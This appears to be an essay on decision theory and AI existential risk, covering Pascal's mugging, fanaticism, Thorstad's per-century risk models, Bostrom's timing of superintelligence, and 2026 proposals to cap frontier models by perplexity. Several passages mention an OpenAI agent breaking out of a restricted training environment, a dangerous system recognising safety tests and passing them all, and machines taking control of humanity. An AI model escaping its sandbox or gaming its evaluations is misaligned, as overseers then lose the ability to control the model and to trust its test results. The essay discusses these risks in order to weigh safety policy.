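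Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 and the philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently. Monton argues that maximising expected value makes sense only over a long series of gambles, and that a person lives only once. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their gambles could average out across the world. This averaging works for moderately small chances, but not for one as small as the mugger's. If all eight billion people took a one in 10 quadrillion gamble every day, they could expect one success in about 3,400 years.

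The simplest version of Monton's proposal fails because any outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. A person who is likely to live ten more happy years has only a tiny chance of living them in any particular way. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest ignoring the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, a person would ignore any result so good that the chance of doing at least that well is below the cut-off, and would treat extremely bad results the same way. However, the cut-off is arbitrary, and its exact position matters greatly. A chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. A chance of 1.1 in 100,000 would still outweigh any certain good if the prize were large enough.

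Risk aversion seems the most natural reason to refuse a long shot. The best-known philosophical theory of it is Lara Buchak's, in which people give extra weight to worse results. A chance p of a prize with utility u, and nothing otherwise, is then worth r(p) × u instead of p × u. If r(p) = p², for example, a one in a million chance counts as one in a trillion. The mugger can still succeed by promising a larger prize, so Buchak's theory avoids fanaticism only if utility also has a limit.

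Risk aversion could even reverse Bostrom's argument. Suppose that human survival has a 60% chance of leading to a wonderful future, worth 100, and a 40% chance of a terrible one, worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20. With r(p) = p², survival is worth −100 + 0.36 × 200, or −28, which is worse than extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that moderate risk aversion could therefore favour hastening extinction over preventing it. This depends on a very bad future being fairly likely, but people who appeal to risk aversion can't assume that it always favours preventing extinction.

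Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, reject both expected utility and Buchak's theory, partly because neither allows attitudes to risk to change with the stakes. They favour weighted averages in which an outcome's weight can depend on how good it is. The value of a gamble becomes

(sum of probability × weight × utility) / (sum of probability × weight)

Suppose that saving n lives has a utility of n and a weight of 1/(1 + n). A one in a million chance of saving any number of lives is then worth at most about a millionth of a life, even though the value of saving lives for certain has no limit. But a 99.9% chance of saving any number of lives is worth at most 999, so saving 1,000 people for certain would be better than a 99.9% chance of saving everyone on Earth. Less extreme weights would only move the problem to larger numbers, because any transitive view that avoids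 fanaticism has to be timid somewhere. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes Bottomley and Williamson's 2025 reply to Wilkinson in the journal *Ethics* as a direct rebuttal.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, responds to the devil's trades by suggesting that people stop using formal decision theory when values are huge, since humans managed without it for most of their history. This is reasonable advice for anyone facing a mugger, but it is less helpful to a government that needs to compare very large stakes when deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting all fanatical gambles conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He therefore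 recommends a more permissive position between fanaticism and its complete rejection.

Refusing the mugger seems reasonable even without a complete theory of why, since every existing theory has at least one consequence about as hard to believe as fanaticism. This doesn't settle whether reducing the risk from AI is anything like paying him.

### If every century is equally dangerous

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives will exist only if humanity survives this century and then about ten million more. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this makes reducing risk today much less valuable than it looks, and that the problem is worst for people who think the risk is high. His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

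v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and don't affect later risks. Their chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

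fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because, when risk is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more deaths now, but humanity can expect a shorter future afterwards. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is worth a tenth of a century, as is cutting it from 2% to 1.8%. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century.

If people instead cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is smaller when the risk is higher. In Bostrom's example, a century contains a billion lives. With a risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ / 0.2, or 50 lives, not 100 million. The pint is worth about four hours of one life.

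Thorstad tries more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950v when it is 0.2%. If every century has the same value, a 10% cut in the risk of every future century, starting from 20%, is worth only five-ninths of v. It is therefore hard to argue that both the stakes and the risk are high unless the risk later falls.

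Existential risk is still important. Cutting it from 20% to 18% would save, on average, about 160 million of the eight billion people alive today, which would justify a great deal of effort even if future generations counted for nothing. Bostrom's 2026 calculation about when to build superintelligence also includes only people who already exist.

### If the danger passes

The main reply to Thorstad's calculation is that risk may not stay the same. Carl Sagan and, later, Toby Ord suggested that humanity is living through a time of perils, in which its technology has become dangerous before it has learned to manage it. If people get through this period, the risk could fall permanently. Thorstad works out the gain for a dangerous period of N centuries. If S is the value of the safe future afterwards, a cut of f in this century's risk is worth

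fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than v. The second is the benefit of a better chance of reaching safety, which can be very large. The table gives the value of cutting the risk by 10% when it is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
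|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

A long dangerous period makes the gain small because humanity probably won't reach the end of it. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has good reason to make Saturday safer. Someone who faces that risk every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever happens on the first day.

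Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. People worry about extinction because technology has become so powerful, and it will become even more powerful. Uniting the world under one government might help, but China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of their governments has now. Settling Mars would protect against asteroids but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

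Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, which is the most important possibility for this subject. An aligned superintelligence might detect engineered diseases, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. If it reduced the risk to 0.01% per century starting next century, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 200v. But if many AI systems kept competing and designing their successors, each generation could bring a new chance of disaster. The risk might then never fall, and Thorstad's simple model would be closer to the truth.

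Even a very safe world might not justify Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction, from asteroids, volcanoes and similar causes, at about one in 10,000 per century. If that were the only risk left after this century, reducing this century's extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth about 100,000 lives, a thousandth of Bostrom's figure. The total risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century to bring the value close to his, so machines would have to protect people from natural disasters as well as from each other.

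Machines able to do all this would need to overrule any government or company that threatened the peace. If people couldn't later change the machines' instructions, they might be safe but disempowered. A future like that could last a very long time, but its value would depend on what the machines allowed people to do. The astronomical stakes argument therefore works only if machine intelligence makes the future both much safer and good for the people in it, and no one yet knows how likely that is.

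### Society's risk and one person's effect

Many experts disagree with people who dismiss concern about AI as Pascal's mugging on the grounds that a catastrophe is absurdly improbable. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied it, and the median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 gave 5% for AI alone. These estimates could be badly wrong, but someone can care about a 5% chance of disaster without believing that tiny chances of enormous outcomes should decide their choices.

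One person's chance of preventing the disaster may still be tiny. Suppose 10,000 people could together lower the risk by one percentage point by working on it for their whole careers. On average, each would lower it by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, each career would save an expected 8,000 of them, or almost one per working day, without counting any future generation. Nobody knows whether 10,000 people could achieve this much, but the example involves a far larger chance and a far smaller prize than the mugger's offer.

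*Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such work with voting. A voter might have a one in ten million chance of deciding a national election. If the better candidate would make 100 million people $1,000 better off each, the vote's expected benefit to them is $10,000 in total. Most people don't regard voting as fanatical, despite the small chance of success. The comparison is imperfect because past elections provide evidence about how often one vote matters, while there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

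Ignoring small probabilities causes trouble when many people's small chances add up. Suppose that a million people each have a one in ten million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that their chances add up to 10%. If each of them ignores chances below one in a million, they all do nothing and lose that 10% chance. They could avoid this by considering what the whole group can achieve. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for protecting the far future. Considering the group doesn't help the mugger's case, though, because a million people who paid him would still have almost no chance of being repaid.

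A government or a leading AI company has far more influence than one voter or researcher. If a licensing rule or treaty could change the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, millions of expected deaths among people now alive would depend on the decision, and the dispute over fanaticism would hardly matter. That dispute matters most for people with very little influence who justify their choices by the size of the distant future.

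### When an action could raise the risk

Suppose someone thinks a policy has a 51% chance of lowering extinction risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is two in 100 million. Using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, that is equivalent to saving 200 million lives. If the two percentages were swapped, the policy would be as bad as 200 million deaths. With stakes this large, changing a guess by two percentage points can move a policy from extremely good to extremely bad, even though the guess is no more reliable than it would be if the stakes were small.

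Asteroid deflection is a real example. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Thorstad reports that Ord and others oppose developing such systems because mining companies or armies might use them and large impacts are very rare.

Balfour's mugger warns that driving past an embassy on the way to the shops carries a tiny risk of crashing into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal's descendant answers that the other shop has bright orange branding, which might make some future leader slightly more impulsive. The descendant suggests treating such effects as equal because nobody can work them out, and the mugger replies that they are very unlikely to be exactly equal. The mugger is right about that, but without evidence about which risk is larger, there is no reason to choose one shop over the other, however much is at stake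 in the future.

Many decisions about AI have plausible reasons on both sides and little evidence about their relative strength. Research that makes AI systems more obedient could prevent a disaster, but it could also make them more profitable and bring more powerful systems sooner. Preventing a small accident may also prevent a ban that the accident would have prompted. A country that speeds up its AI development to stay ahead of a rival may start a race that it hoped to avoid.

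Finding out whether a policy would raise or lower the risk can be worth more than adopting it immediately. If it is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by one in a million, adopting it now has an expected benefit of zero. If people could first learn its effect and adopt it only if it lowered the risk, the expected benefit would be a reduction of one in two million. Waiting to learn has its own risks when a dangerous system may be built soon, and those also need estimating.

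## Whether and when to build such machines

About 170,000 people die every day, many from disease and ageing. An aligned superintelligence might be able to save most of them, so waiting to build one also puts lives at risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when people should launch one if only the interests of people now alive count. He leaves future generations for later work, although his best-known calculation is about 10¹⁶ future lives.

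Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation will die soon anyway.

### Forty years or 1,400

In Bostrom's simplest case, people have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, launching now brings more expected years than never launching when

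(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The chance of death therefore has to be below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that research lowers the risk by the same fraction every year. Let m be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), n the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. His formula for the best date then amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch when the risk has fallen to

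(m − n) / (m + r)

The table gives the results for several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
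| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. If the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching now gives people an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 8.8 years raises that to 774. But a fifth of them die before the launch, which still has a 32% chance of killing everyone else.

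The model probably exaggerates the harm from a short wait. Its constant death rate of one in 40 a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The rate is this low because most people are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon. If the death rate among people now alive rose to only a little over 1% in 20 years' time, the best wait in this example would be about 20 years instead of nine.

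### Patience, age and the value of extra years

Many people care less about years in the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of present life, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. In the example with a starting risk of 50%, it lengthens the best wait from 8.8 years to 15.3. If life after the launch is twice as good, the wait falls to 5.7 years, partly because impatient people don't want to put off a better life.

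An extra decade may also matter less to someone who expects to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of n years is proportional to about n^0.74. Someone with these preferences would reject the coin toss but still value 1,400 years 14 times as much as 40, so without discounting the limit falls only to 93%.

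People of different ages would choose different launch dates. In the same example without discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

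Better medicine would favour a later launch. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they would face over ten years at today's death rates. Bostrom calculates the effect of lower death rates, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because ordinary medical progress is the main alternative way to get the benefit he is counting.

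### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to AGI. He expects very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

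On these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases the best plan even includes speeding up the work that leads to AGI, so that the period of rapid safety research starts sooner.

He also lets the length of the pause depend on test results. In this version, people initially treat seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. One pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. People can then launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

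However, a dangerous system that recognised the tests might pass them all, and the estimate would then fall when it should rise. The expected burst of safety progress is plausible, but no one has measured it. Companies would also have to stop just when their systems had become most valuable. Bostrom accepts that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause alone for long.

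### Future generations and the 97% bargain

Including future generations changes the result much more than any of Bostrom's adjustments. He cites a 2021 model by D. Binder that weighs the one-off risk from superintelligence against the risk from other dangers during the wait. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that these other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date is about 64 years away, when that risk is about 2%.

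Even a little concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. If people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect their descendants, they could wait about 22 years in this example instead of nine. The risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. But with Bostrom's high death rate, 42% of them would die before the launch instead of 20%.

Another objection is that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the rest. If the survivors lived 1,400 years each, the average across the original population would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that everyone has now. Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of doom could stand for the expected share of people who die. Killing 97% of people is arguably better for humanity than Bostrom's gamble, because the survivors could have children, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance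 of leaving nobody alive.

Bostrom has replied that he meant the simple model to show only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He adds that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal results even if everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to reject the massacre, but they also mean that a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

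In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people before building superintelligence. He suspects most people would turn down a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and he considers it paternalistic to overrule them because a model shows they would gain. People who die during a delay may not have agreed to it either, but failing to rescue someone is importantly different from exposing them to a new danger.

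The model also counts only deaths caused by AI as failures. If machines took control and kept people healthy but powerless for 1,400 years, that would count as a complete success. Bostrom notes that, on his assumptions, the acceptable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Anyone who cares about human control should therefore accept much less risk than the model allows.

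Bostrom states that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls an earlier passage, which sets future generations aside, a "deniability clause" and fears that AI companies will use the paper to justify rushing. Studying one moral view at a time is reasonable, and the limits of the analysis are clear to anyone who reads the whole paper. But Bostrom also offers a practical slogan, which readers could easily mistake for advice that considers everyone's interests.

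### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asks how many years people should run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Suppose it raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as

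value of a year of life / a year's consumption < 10% / 1% = 10

Suppose this ratio is about six today. It rises as people get richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. How long people should run the AI depends heavily on how fast the ratio rises. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, but there would be a 33% chance that everyone had died. If doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, people should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4% that everyone dies.

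Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Lower death rates explain most of the difference between Jones's approach and Bostrom's, because the value of extra years diminishes much more slowly than the value of extra money. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to cure ageing should therefore be far more cautious than Bostrom's tables suggest.

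Jones later examined how much people should spend on reducing the risk. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Large spending on safety could therefore be worthwhile even for people who don't care about future generations, provided the money reduces the risk.

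### Precaution and keeping options open

Precaution doesn't require knowing the probability of a disaster. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective ways of preventing it. This is a good argument for testing and securing AI systems before anyone has proved that they are dangerous.

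A stricter version would forbid anything that might end in catastrophe. It gives little guidance to someone who counts only people now alive, because all of them will eventually die if nobody cures ageing. The guidance is much clearer for someone who counts future generations, since extinction, unlike a delay, would end every later chance to put things right.

Waiting also keeps options open, because a superintelligence may be impossible to withdraw once launched. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and people discount the future at 3% a year. In Bostrom's model, launching now is worth 16.3 years of present life and never launching is worth 18.2. If five years of research would reveal the true risk, people could wait and launch only if it was 10%. That plan is worth 22.4 years, even after allowing for deaths during the wait.

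Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. Without discounting, launching beats never launching even at a 90% risk, so learning which of the two risks was real wouldn't affect that choice. People could also lose the option to wait if a rival launched first, or the option to launch if a temporary pause became a permanent ban. Bostrom fears such a ban because each group in charge might find its own reason for delay.

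### The choices of 2026

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused both training and testing of its strongest models in September, after one of its agents broke out of a restricted training environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the dates as 20 September to 1 October and adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

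If the pause delayed superintelligence by its full 11 days, about 1.9 million people, or one in 4,300, would die in that time. Counting only people now alive, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points. It resembles the kind of pause Bostrom finds most attractive, in which a leading company gives up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when competitors catch up, but this also limits how long it can last.

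OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost" and wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the first version of OpenAI's proposal on 23 November. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

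A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. That gives control a value that Bostrom's model leaves out. They would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, and would require developers to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Like Bostrom's testing policy, this has the advantage of basing the timing on evidence instead of a date. But as Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

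Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of ten, and a better model would score lower. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This measurement leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks.

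Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says he wants to work with other companies on shared measures but thinks perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports two of Anthropic's concerns, that a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the time under the limit to find better training methods. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability without changing the pretraining score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,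 Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity although they were released almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress in between.

A limit that kept companies from improving pretraining could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models followed the same pattern, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into everything else.

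In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit ended. They would still support a limit with a reasonable independent referee, since it would gain time and governments or companies could improve it later. That seems right, as long as nobody treats slow progress on this one measure as proof of safety.

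On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree to a broader principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The principle would rule out a superintelligence that kept people healthy but powerless. If "always" is meant literally, it would also prevent later generations from choosing to share power with machines they had come to trust.

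An agreement to limit AI would also need enforcement. Bostrom warns that weak enforcement could leave AI development to secret projects and the least cooperative countries, while strict worldwide enforcement could make a ban permanent or lead towards a totalitarian government. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests a narrower agreement in which both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors could check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.
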